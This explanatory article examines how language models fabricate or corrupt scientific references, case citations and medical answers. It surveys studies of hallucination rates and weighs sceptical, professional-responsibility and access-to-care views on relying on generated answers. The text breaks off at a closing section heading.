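# Relying on Language Models for Scientific References, Medical Answers and Legal Information

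## How a language model produces a reference, a medical answer or a legal citation

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a language model with a chat interface. People ask chatbots for scientific references, medical advice and court decisions that support an argument, and some hand the results to a teacher, a journal, a doctor or a judge. Relying on generated content means acting on it or passing it on as true. Verifying it means checking it against the original source first. Language models hallucinate, which means they present false or unfounded content as fact, in the same fluent prose as the rest of an answer. People therefore disagree about how much verification is needed before relying on what they generate.

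False citations are the easiest hallucinations to document, since a cited work either exists or does not. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classifies 100 false citations from papers that NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, accepted in 2025. Readers found others in the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report and in a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. Deloitte had to refund A$98,000 for its report.

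### Writing by prediction

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's completions are close to random. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers inside it, until words such as "right" or "around" become likely completions. The model works with tokens, which OpenAI describes as whole words, parts of words or punctuation. To write an answer, the program computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

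According to OpenAI, a model's weights hold patterns and no copies of the training documents, but a model can still reproduce a passage that occurred often enough in training. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, a 2025 paper, builds on earlier evidence that models are more likely to reproduce text that appears more often in their training data. A model is therefore much more likely to give a correct reference for a famous paper, whose title and authors appear in thousands of reference lists, than for an obscure one.

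When the pattern runs out, the form survives. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, with no web search. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, a different university and a different year. All three titles sound like computer science dissertations, and all three are wrong, as are the years. The company's own summary, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), explains the contrast between good form and bad fact. Spelling follows consistent rules, so a model with enough text to learn from stops making spelling mistakes. A stranger's birthday follows no rule at all, and the training text carries no labels that mark statements as true or false. (Kalai and colleagues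 turn this into a statistical theory of hallucination.)

### One reference, taken apart

Ben Williamson, an education researcher, edits a journal that received a manuscript citing a Williamson paper that does not exist. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) recounts a search for the title, which turned up a second version of the reference. This version credits Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva with a 2022 paper they never wrote, "Education Governance and Datafication", in *Education and Information Technologies*, volume 27, pages 3515 to 3531.

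A model could produce such a reference from left to right, choosing each part to fit what came before. Williamson and Piattoeva are a likely pair of names because they have published together; Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, lists their work on related topics from 2019 and 2020. After those names, "governance" and "datafication" are likely title words. A journal with "Education" in its name fits a title about education, and 2022 is a believable year for two people who were writing together shortly before. The volume and page numbers need only be the right length. Nothing in this process checks the finished reference against a library catalogue. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a later analysis of the same reference, which also concludes that such citations recombine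 real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

It is less clear whether a language model wrote this particular reference. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found papers citing it that are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Those papers come from very poor outlets and their dates may be false, but people also garble references and copy garbled ones from each other.

Many references end with a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to an article's page at the publisher. Much of a DOI is arbitrary, so the surrounding words give a model almost no help in predicting it. Some models write such codes one digit at a time. For example, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), who describe a science model built at Meta in *Galactica*, split every number into single digits before training. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations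 in Scientific Publishing Agents*, note that in earlier studies the title was consistently the most accurate part of a generated reference and the DOI the least accurate. A wrong identifier may lead nowhere or, worse, to somebody else's article, where the working link can make the reference seem real. Ansari's collection includes a paper called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with five named authors and a valid identifier from the preprint server arXiv. The identifier opens a real paper with a different title and different authors, so a reader who checks only that the link opens a scholarly article has not verified the reference.

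Case citations have the same structure. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson mention a brief that cites "Vela v. City of Houston, 216 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001)". The citation gives the parties, then the volume (216), the reporter and the page (659), with the court and year in parentheses. "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the US federal appeals courts. The correct volume is 276, so one wrong digit directs readers to the wrong volume. A person made this error, before chatbots were in wide use. A model that generates a citation from scratch can easily match a Texas city with the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, but the volume number presents the same problem as a DOI.

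A drug dose is shorter than a reference, with only a name, a number, a unit and an interval. The right number follows the name of a common painkiller in a great many documents, so a model will tend to reproduce it. The model has less text to learn from when a drug is rarely prescribed or the dose must be adjusted to a small child's weight, and "5 mg" and "50 mg" read equally well. A dose also has no identifier to look up, which makes it harder to check than a reference. Rao and Callison-Burch call bibliographic details one of the few kinds of model output that anyone can check against an authoritative record.

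### Memory and retrieval

Everything so far describes a model answering from memory, using only its weights. Tay compares this to asking a person to cite papers without letting them look anything up. The alternative is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the passages it finds to the user's question. The model then writes its answer from those passages.

Some academic search tools don't let the model write references itself. In one design that Tay describes, the database gives each passage a unique code, and the model writes only that code where a citation belongs. An ordinary program checks that the code matches a passage from the search, then replaces the code with the stored reference. Since the model never writes an author or a title, it has no opportunity to invent one. In a test of 100 references, Tay found that such tools almost never did. The model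 can still misreport what a passage says, and the design requires a closed collection of known documents, which a chatbot searching the open web does not have.

Users often cannot tell whether a reference came from a model's memory or from a database, because both look the same on the screen and whether a chatbot searches can depend on the product, the subscription and the question. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch forced three models to use web search, accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. They attribute the gap to heavy reliance on memory, though search engines also index new papers late, which would account for some of it. A displayed link is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT in late 2025 to find the nonexistent Williamson and Piattoeva paper, it said that the paper existed and pointed to a web page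 from another journal, which had itself cited the paper. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, depending on the wording of the question.

### Four kinds of error and how to detect them

An invented reference is a citation to a paper, book or court decision that does not exist. One of Ansari's examples credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in a real engineering journal, which never published it. One failed search is not enough to show that a reference is invented, because some real works exist only in print or are missing from the main indexes. For Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026), investigators first searched academic databases and accepted a result as a match at 90 percent similarity or more. A language model with a search engine then looked for works the databases had missed. The model could confirm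 that a reference was real but could not rule that it was invented, so people checked the remainder by hand. A Google Scholar entry would not have been enough to confirm a reference, because Google Scholar also creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, such as the paper that Williamson never wrote, which had 43 citations there.

A corrupted reference cites a real work but gets details wrong. A paper accepted by NeurIPS cited "MuSR", a real study of reasoning in language models, but left out two of its authors, added someone who had no part in it, and gave the wrong conference and year. Searching for the title finds the study, which seems to confirm the citation. Readers can find the errors only by comparing every field with the publisher's record. Ansari, who sorted all 100 citations alone, counts 66 as wholly made up and 27 as mixtures of real and false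 details, but concedes that the boundary can be ambiguous. Another of the 100 citations, for example, lists nine engineers who did write a paper together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume and pages.

Unsupported citations pass both of these checks. The work exists and every detail is right, but it does not support the claim it is cited for. A chatbot might cite a trial in adults for a claim about children, or a genuine court decision for a rule the court never laid down. Ansari's 100 cases could hardly include any, because they come from a tool that looks for citations that it can't match to a real work. To detect an unsupported citation, a reader has to open the document and read the relevant passage, which requires access to the text. Liu and colleagues planted errors in old legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It caught every nonexistent case, but only 18.2%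 of the citations that gave the wrong page of the right case, largely because free legal databases often leave out the official page numbers.

A statement can also be true and correctly sourced but not fit the user's situation. Suppose someone asks for the usual adult dose of an anti-inflammatory painkiller and receives the right figure with a link to the official leaflet. The person has kidney disease, for which doctors generally advise against such drugs, but did not mention it. Or suppose a tenant asks how long they have to answer an eviction notice and gets the deadline for a neighbouring state. Neither answer is a hallucination, and checking it against its source will only confirm it. To spot the error, someone has to know the person's circumstances and enough medicine or law to see which ones matter. When people leave out the decisive fact, it is often because they do not know it matters.

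### Galactica, the first public warning

Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta publicly released Galactica, a language model built for scientific knowledge. Taylor and colleagues wanted it to relieve researchers of information overload, and hoped that a model able to "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge" would replace the search engine. They trained it on a selected collection that included 48 million papers, and left out retrieval to see how well the model could do using only its weights. Special markers around the references in the training text let users ask for a citation at any point in a sentence.

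In Taylor and colleagues' own tests, the largest version of Galactica was given 644 machine learning concepts and named the paper that introduced the concept in 51.9% of cases, compared with 30.9% for the best search system they tested. When a search system is wrong, it still returns a real paper from its index, but a model generating a reference from its weights can name a paper that doesn't exist. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged this danger, writing that weights may blend pieces of information together, that practical applications would need some way of assuring correctness, and that there was a strong case for adding retrieval later.

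Meta released a public demo of Galactica and advertised that the model could summarise the literature, solve mathematical problems and generate encyclopedia articles, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Vice reported in *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* that users soon found it crediting real researchers with papers that do not exist. Queries such as "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of a filter. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked the demo a series of questions and reported that the output was always "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes".

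Meta took the Galactica demo down on 17 November 2022, within three days of its release. In its official statement, Meta thanked the community for its feedback and gave no reason. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the critics, complaining on Twitter that it was no longer possible "to have some fun by casually misusing it". A year later Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at the company, told VentureBeat that Meta had acted so that people "were not misled into using it". Pineau said Galactica was a research project that the public had treated as a product for writing papers. Pineau also maintained that it hallucinated less than other models of the time. That may well be true, but a lower rate is little help to a reader who cannot tell which references are false.

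ChatGPT had the same weakness when it launched on 30 November, and OpenAI acknowledged this in the announcement. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and VentureBeat reports that 100 million people were using it every week by November 2023. Some of its legal use appears in court records. Liu and colleagues, combining their own search with other trackers, count more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations, from both lawyers and people representing themselves. The number of people who put legal questions to a chatbot must be far larger, because the count leaves out people whose citations were sound, people whose false citations went unnoticed, and people who never went to court.

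## Three views on when generated answers can be relied on

Everyone in this dispute accepts that language models hallucinate, but they disagree about what people may do with an answer that might be false. Sceptics hold that nobody should rely on generated text as it stands, because developers build chatbots to sound right and a false answer looks like a true one. Courts, bar associations and journal editors let people use generated text if a named person verifies the content and takes responsibility for it. Advocates of wider access to medical and legal help reply that errors are becoming rarer, and that generated answers should be compared with the help a person would otherwise get, which is often none.

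Suppose a parent asks a chatbot at midnight how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. A sceptic would tell the parent to ignore the number and read the leaflet. A judge or an editor would ask who has checked the number, and at midnight only the parent is available to check it. An advocate of access would ask what the parent would have done without the chatbot. The parent might have guessed from the adult dose.

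### Built to sound right

The harshest sceptics borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. On Frankfurt's account, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter only wants to make an impression and does not care whether the words are true. Some philosophers think this term describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucination" does. They argue that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so does not intend to convey the truth, or has something like intentions, which come from training that aimed at text a person might have written. In both cases, truth is not the aim. Rocks have no interest in truth either, but the term does not apply to them because they don't produce sentences that read like assertions.

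A language model produces correct and invented references by the same process, so engineers have no separate fault to find and repair. The word "hallucinate" obscures this because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and sometimes malfunctions. These philosophers also suspect that the metaphor encourages the wrong remedy. Connecting the model to real sources would cure faulty perception, but a model that has just received a real document still writes whatever continuation is likely.

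This argument alone shows little about whether generated answers can be relied on. People rely on thermometers, which have no concern for the truth. The philosophers themselves accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know how often such answers are wrong and whether the wrong ones can be recognised.

Sceptics have a better argument about recognising errors. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers, and the model is trained to be more likely to write the kind they preferred. They can mark down only the errors they notice, so this training tends to remove obvious errors but leave plausible ones. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, complain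 that such methods optimise rhetoric over truth and favour simple questions with easily checked answers over complex ones.

Sandra Wachter and two co-authors at the Oxford Internet Institute worry less about blatant inventions than about small mistakes in a confident tone, which they call careless speech. An answer to a factual question counts as careless speech if an average user would reasonably take it as true and it has at least one of seven defects. It may contain a false or invented statement, cite a source it does not draw on, or misreport a document. It may leave out necessary context or present one school of thought as the whole debate. It may also give no sources, or show no uncertainty where it should.

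One of their examples comes from Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. When someone asked in December 2023 why Boris Johnson had been indicted, it described a political scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article. Johnson had never been indicted. The article discussed the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump, and the chatbot had mixed them up. Many readers would catch that error, but fewer would notice the one ChatGPT made when it listed explicit consent as a necessary legal basis for processing personal data under the EU's data protection law. Consent is only one of several possible bases, but the answer would seem believable to people used to cookie consent banners.

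Wachter and colleagues describe language models as "incidental truth tellers" because the most common answer in the training text is often, but not always, correct. They consider "bullshit" a useful starting point but an incomplete description. The term, which implies indifference to truth, would fit a model trained only to predict text, but developers then add constraints, some of them meant to make answers true. They attribute the carelessness to providers' design decisions and propose a legal duty on providers to minimise it. The University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024) lists some of what this would involve, including openness about training data and limitations, and fact checking and confidence scores built into the answers.

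The definition of careless speech is too broad to serve as a guide to reliance. It covers a chatbot's answer that gives the correct year of John F. Kennedy's assassination without a source, and it would also cover much of what most teachers say. The definition is more useful to a regulator who wants better products than to a reader deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

In January 2026, the patient-safety organisation ECRI gave hospitals a more practical warning. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks chatbot misuse above the sudden loss of access to patient records and above falsified medical products. According to ECRI, chatbots have suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether a surgeon using an electrical instrument could place the return electrode, the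 pad that carries current out of the body, over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot answered that this was acceptable, and a person without surgical training would have had no reason to doubt it, but the placement could have burned the patient.

ECRI's warning is narrower than its top ranking suggests. Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI deliberately tested general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and excluded products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health. ECRI's *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026* objects that chatbots "are not designed or regulated for healthcare purposes", but the point about design does not apply to the excluded health products. ECRI acknowledges that chatbots can give valuable help, and it advises patients and clinicians to verify every answer with a knowledgeable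 source.

The sceptics are right only if errors remain hard for ordinary users to spot even as models improve. They must also assume that people lose little by not relying on generated answers. That is reasonable for a scholar with a library, and for the parent if the leaflet is still in the box, but less so for someone with no knowledgeable source to consult.

### A person who answers for it

In 2023 Judge Kevin Castel penalised two New York lawyers who had filed a brief citing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. Castel saw nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but he found that existing rules made lawyers responsible for ensuring the accuracy of their filings and that these two had abandoned that responsibility. Under the US federal rules, anyone who signs a court paper, lawyer or not, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it.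 A 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion likewise applies lawyers' ordinary duties to their use of generative AI.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors does not accept chatbots as authors, because they cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy. It holds the human authors responsible for what they submit, including any generated text. The journal *Science* banned generated text in January 2023 but lifted the ban before the end of the year.

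The main reason to prefer a duty to verify citations over a ban on chatbots is that the harm from a wrong citation does not depend on the tool that produced it. A person put the wrong volume number in the brief that cited Vela v. City of Houston. A duty to verify covers that error as well as citations made up by a chatbot. A ban would not have prevented that error, and it would forbid a brief written with a chatbot even if every citation was correct.

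Courts can also enforce a duty more easily. A judge who doubts a citation can look it up, but cannot reliably tell whether a chatbot drafted a paragraph. Search engines and word processors now generate text too, so a lawyer may use a language model without opening a chatbot. A court also needs someone it can hold to account. Even Wachter and colleagues, who would put more of the burden on providers, agree that the law cannot hold a language model directly accountable for its output.

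Rules about particular tools also go out of date quickly. In Microsoft Research's podcast *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, the three people who wrote a 2023 book on medical AI look back at their predictions. One of them, the journalist Carey Goldberg, wants regulation but points out that a rule that makes sense today may not in six months. Isaac Kohane, a physician who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School, worries that premature regulation could focus on the wrong thing.

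OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a policy paper, applies similar reasoning to doctors. Clinicians already have a duty to explain diagnoses and treatments honestly, and OpenAI would let that duty govern what they tell patients about AI. It opposes blanket disclosure rules because it expects them to cause "notification fatigue" without improving patients' understanding. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this arrangement, which places the burden on the professionals who use its products. It does accept one outright ban, on automated systems that present themselves as licensed clinicians.

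Some doctors already work this way without any special rule. Sara Murray, the chief health AI officer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), tells Microsoft Research that on hospital rounds she gives ChatGPT complex cases along with her own thinking, asks what else there might be, and uses the suggestions that seem sound. Another guest, Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford, recalls a medical visit summary that misstated how much Tylenol (paracetamol) the patient could take. As a physician, she knew the dose was wrong. When she then gave ChatGPT the whole summary and asked whether it contained any mistakes, it found the same one. A chatbot can evidently help with checking, but both doctors knew enough to judge its answers themselves.

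Checking an answer must also take less work than doing the task without a chatbot. A lawyer can usually find out in a minute or two that a case does not exist, but reading the real ones may be the work the chatbot was supposed to save. People must also keep checking when nobody is watching. Kohane suspects that doctors in trials of AI-written notes are meticulous because they know researchers are monitoring them. He expects "much less inspection" in routine use, once the attention moves elsewhere.

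Outside the professions, usually no one takes formal responsibility for an answer. A patient who asks about a symptom is both the user and the person who will suffer if the answer is wrong, so a duty to verify amounts to telling the patient to be careful. Chatbot providers do give such warnings, and Wachter and colleagues collected the ones displayed in 2023 and 2024. Google told users of its chatbot Gemini to double-check responses and offered a button for doing so, but warned that this feature could also make mistakes. Microsoft promoted Bing as similar to a research assistant and advised people to check the facts before acting on its responses. A lawyer may know how to follow such advice. A parent with a feverish child can compare the dose with the medicine's leaflet, but someone with an unexplained pain may have nothing to compare the answer with.

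### Compared with what?

In the 2024 article "Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have", Kohane argued that most discussions of medical AI make the wrong comparison. He repeats the argument to Microsoft Research, saying that people should compare AI with the medicine available today, not with "the medicine we imagine we have" or would like to have. In Boston, he says, even doctors in training at Massachusetts General Hospital cannot find a primary care doctor. Someone facing a six-month wait can at least show a chatbot a picture of a rash and ask what it is likely to be.

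KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* describes how Tammy MacDonald, who lives near Boston and has private insurance, looked for a new doctor after hers died suddenly. She needed more blood pressure medication and a follow-up appointment after a breast cancer scare. She called ten practices, and none was taking new patients. A few offered her an appointment, but only in 18 to 24 months.

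Robert Wachter, in *ChatGPT Health*, makes the same argument with a favourite line of Joe Biden's: "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative." Wachter, a physician at UCSF (not Sandra Wachter of Oxford), had been reluctant to recommend general chatbots to patients, partly because they answered without knowing the patient's history or asking the questions a doctor would ask. ChatGPT Health, which can import a user's medical records, changed his mind. He asked it whether he should take a daily aspirin after a brief neurological event. It found the reasons for caution in his records, including an earlier bleed inside the skull, and reached much the same conclusion as two expert physicians. He discloses that OpenAI has shown potential interest in supporting a documentary he is planning. He was also unusually well placed to judge the answer, because he is a doctor and already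 had two expert opinions.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) uses usage figures to make the case for access. It reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But a clinic that keeps those hours on weekdays is closed for 73% of the week, so the figure does not show that people turn to ChatGPT because the clinic is shut. OpenAI also counts more than 580,000 health messages a week from US "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital, though its state-by-state figures for a sample month add up to only about 555,000. Whichever number is right, people who live that far from a hospital may still have a doctor.

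The individual stories that OpenAI tells are more persuasive, though the company chose them. Ayrin Santoso, who lives in San Francisco, described her mother's sudden loss of vision to ChatGPT. Her family in Indonesia had put it down to fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, found it was high, and went to hospital. The alternative to ChatGPT's answer was a relative's guess, and the warning was easy to check with a cheap instrument.

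The legal version of the argument is about people who cannot afford a lawyer. US Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the federal judiciary's year-end report for 2023 that AI could help them with basic questions, such as where to find a court form and how to fill it in. Advocates of wider access to legal help point out that a tenant facing eviction may otherwise miss the deadline or go to court without knowing that a defence exists. Even an imperfect explanation of the procedure may be a large improvement for that tenant, but if it contains an invented case, the tenant would have difficulty discovering it.

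Supporters of this view also expect errors to keep getting rarer. Kohane thinks hallucination is becoming less of a problem for doctors, because the rate is falling and because doctors mostly use chatbots to jog their memory and then judge the answer themselves. He argues that faults in software are easier to find and correct than faults in people. He says researchers can measure a model's bias at scale and at least partly correct it, whereas nobody can measure the biases of 100,000 practising doctors, let alone change them.

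In a 2026 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla predicted that AI working alone would eventually give better care than doctors who use it. If they are right, a doctor who overrules the AI could make care worse, and doctors would have much less reason to check its answers. Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, calls their prediction bold and sees reason for caution in medicine's long experience of trying to measure and improve the quality of care.

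Kohane makes his comparison on the condition that AI does not cause catastrophic harm. His example is a model that raises the dose of a medication by 20% without anyone noticing, which increases the complication rate from 1% to 5%. A widely used model could harm far more patients this way than one doctor making the same error. He therefore proposes MedLog, which would record each decision with the exact version of the AI and the data it had, much like an aircraft's black box. Robert Wachter wants chatbots for patients to go through something like the licensing and board certification of doctors.

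Their comparison also assumes that people would otherwise have nothing, or something worse than a chatbot. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that patients can have a claim to medical AI where it significantly improves their outcomes, but it concedes that poor care may be worse than no care. Sometimes the alternative is a doctor. Robert Wachter discusses a lawsuit against OpenAI over a 55-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT about dizziness, groin pain and other symptoms for more than a year. ChatGPT sometimes recommended medical help and sometimes discouraged him from seeking it. He was eventually taken to hospital with a massive blood clot in the lungs. Wachter doubts the suit's claim that following the chatbot's advice to recline caused the clot, but he guesses that a physician who heard the symptoms would have told the man to come in at least once.

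### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether developers are getting models to stop inventing material. If they are, the sceptics lose their most vivid examples, though Sandra Wachter and her colleagues could answer that subtle errors always worried them more. Courts and journals would have fewer inventions to deal with, but the last few may be the hardest to catch, because people who have checked fifty references and found nothing wrong are likely to skip the fifty-first.

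It is also unclear how much access to real sources helps. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research and the third author of the 2023 book, remembers thinking when he first encountered retrieval that it would solve all the problems of hallucination. It "turned out to be a lot harder", he tells Microsoft Research. OpenAI maintains that answers become more reliable when they draw on the right documents, such as a patient's records or insurance plan. Sceptics reply that a model can misreport a document it has just retrieved, as Bing's chatbot did with the article on Johnson. A link helps people verify an answer if they read the source.

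Emanuel and Khosla rely on AI's performance on core medical tasks, and Robert Wachter would include standardised tests in any approval of a chatbot for patients. Both positions depend on success in tests carrying over to ordinary use. Exam questions usually contain the facts a candidate needs, but a patient may leave out the decisive symptom or mention it last. Lee doubts that the licensing of doctors is a good model for AI, because it is designed for human candidates, who are presumed to have common sense and some care for life, and so it never tests for either.

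The courts' and journals' approach depends most on whether people check generated answers. If professionals check them reliably, sceptics have little reason to object to professional use. If they don't, a signature only establishes who is to blame for errors. Checking also matters to Kohane's argument, because he counts on doctors to judge chatbots' suggestions for themselves.

The last dispute is over who bears the harm from an error, and evidence alone cannot settle it. When a lawyer files an invented case, the court can fine the lawyer, but the client may lose the case, and the other side has already paid someone to search for a decision that does not exist. A patient who acts on a wrong dose bears the harm personally. In the University of Oxford statement, Sandra Wachter complains that current incentives serve to reduce developers' liability and maximise profit "rather than making the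 technology more truthful". She and her colleagues also count as harm the spread of small errors into what others read and into the text that trains later models, though no single user feels it. Kohane and Robert Wachter weigh the harm from wrong answers against the harm to people who get no answer, such as a patient with a two-year wait for an appointment. Harm to those people rarely appears in incident reports or lawsuits, because there is no chatbot answer to report.

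## Are invented references disappearing as models improve?

Invented references have not disappeared, but the newest and strongest models rarely produce them, at least on subjects that many people have written about. In tests from 2026, the share of references that were invented ranged from close to zero to half. Much of that range comes from differences in which model the researchers chose, whether it could search, how obscure the topic was, and how firmly they asked for references.

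### The first counts

In February 2023, three researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 20 medical questions and, after each answer, whether it had references. They planned to rate the references for relevance, but changed the plan when they could not find the first six. Of the 59 references they looked up, 41 (69%) did not exist. Nearly all 59 named a recognised organisation or authors who had published on the subject, and some titles closely matched the question. When asked about haloperidol for delirious patients in intensive care, ChatGPT cited a "randomized, placebo-controlled trial" of the drug in these patients, but no such trial had been published.

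Later that year, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines, then checked all 636 references by hand (described in Naser, 2026, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*). GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was smaller on a harder task. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, gave chatbots the selection criteria of 11 published reviews on shoulder injuries and asked them to find the studies. The hallucination rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of the title, first author and year were wrong, so the rates include badly corrupted references as well as invented ones. Few of the remaining references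 were useful, and only 16 of GPT-4's 119 references appeared in the original reviews.

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, is the standard early work on language models and case law. It mentions a dissent that ChatGPT attributed to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, although she had voted with the majority. The researchers asked models direct questions about randomly selected federal cases, such as which court had decided a case and who had written the opinion. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88% of the time. These figures are not comparable with Walters and Wilder's, because a chatbot writing a literature review can cite works that appeared often in its training data, while Dahl and colleagues asked about specific cases, and most federal cases are obscure.

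### What counts as invented

Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, ran one of the largest recent tests. He collected 69,557 citations from ten models that answered from memory. A program compared each citation with three scholarly databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, based mostly on the title and less on the authors and year. Naser classed any citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated. By that measure, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

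Most of these failures cited real works. About 58% of them scored between 65 and 79, a band that Naser labels "probable real", and a model with web search found 71 of the 75 citations it checked from that band. If the cutoff is 65 instead of 80, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Another 11% of the failures, or about 4.5% of all the citations, bore little or no resemblance to any real work. The rest were near misses, which could be mangled versions of real references or invented titles that resemble real ones. The share of invented references across the ten models is therefore probably between 4.5% and 17%.

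The cutoff also affects how much the newer models seem to have improved. Between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, the failure rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% by the strict measure, but only from 16.7% to 9.3% by the looser one. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model of the same generation as GPT-5-mini, had a failure rate of 17.8% by the looser measure, which is no improvement on GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5 by either measure. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models tested were the companies' small, cheap ones, so the results do not show how their best models would have done.

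Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of automatic matching by having two specialists check every reference by hand, without knowing which model had written it. On 10 March 2026, they asked the paid versions of three chatbots for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. Of the 300 references, 85 (28.3%) did not exist and another 80 had errors. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and xAI's Grok-4 50%. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024, so the newest model was not the most accurate.

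Seifi and Seyfi tested the models under severe conditions. They switched search off and told the models to answer only from their training data, list exactly ten papers per topic, include only papers from 2020 or later, and fabricate nothing. A model that could recall only six suitable papers had to break one of these instructions. The researchers used the ordinary web interface to reflect how clinicians work, but a clinician has no reason to switch search off before asking for references. The test is good evidence of what these models can recall, but weaker evidence of what their users usually receive.

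### The same prompts, three years later

Results published on 2 November 2026 seem to suggest the opposite. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford University tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held for 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same test across the range of models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They called a finding "expired" if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026. By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, including the finding that chatbots fabricate citations.

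In their case study, Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that the models "rarely output fabricated citations, though some models still do". Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their chart as showing that the best models' fabrication rates are at or approaching zero. He adds that any rate above 0.00% is too high.

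Queen and Zou's work is the best evidence that stronger models invent fewer references, because the prompts stayed the same while the models improved. But the finding could be labelled "expired" once the invention rate fell from 55% to a fifth of that, or 11%, when models would still be inventing about one reference in ten. The trend line can also fall that far while rates for individual models stay high. The case study, which reports much lower rates for the strongest models, is therefore more informative than the label.

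Walters and Wilder's prompts also don't cover everything that people ask. They request short reviews of topics from across the disciplines, for which a model can often draw on well-known works. Queen and Zou put hallucinations in niche domains, along with invented names of software packages, in a different category, "weakened", which means that the effect has shrunk but is still there. Seifi and Seyfi's questions, such as those about epilepsy that persists under anaesthesia, belong to such a niche.

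Turner points to an April 2026 journal article that generalizes about generative AI from a test of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Such articles can be right about the model tested but mislead readers about the models they use now. Readers who see a hallucination rate should first check which model was tested and when.

### Free models and court cases

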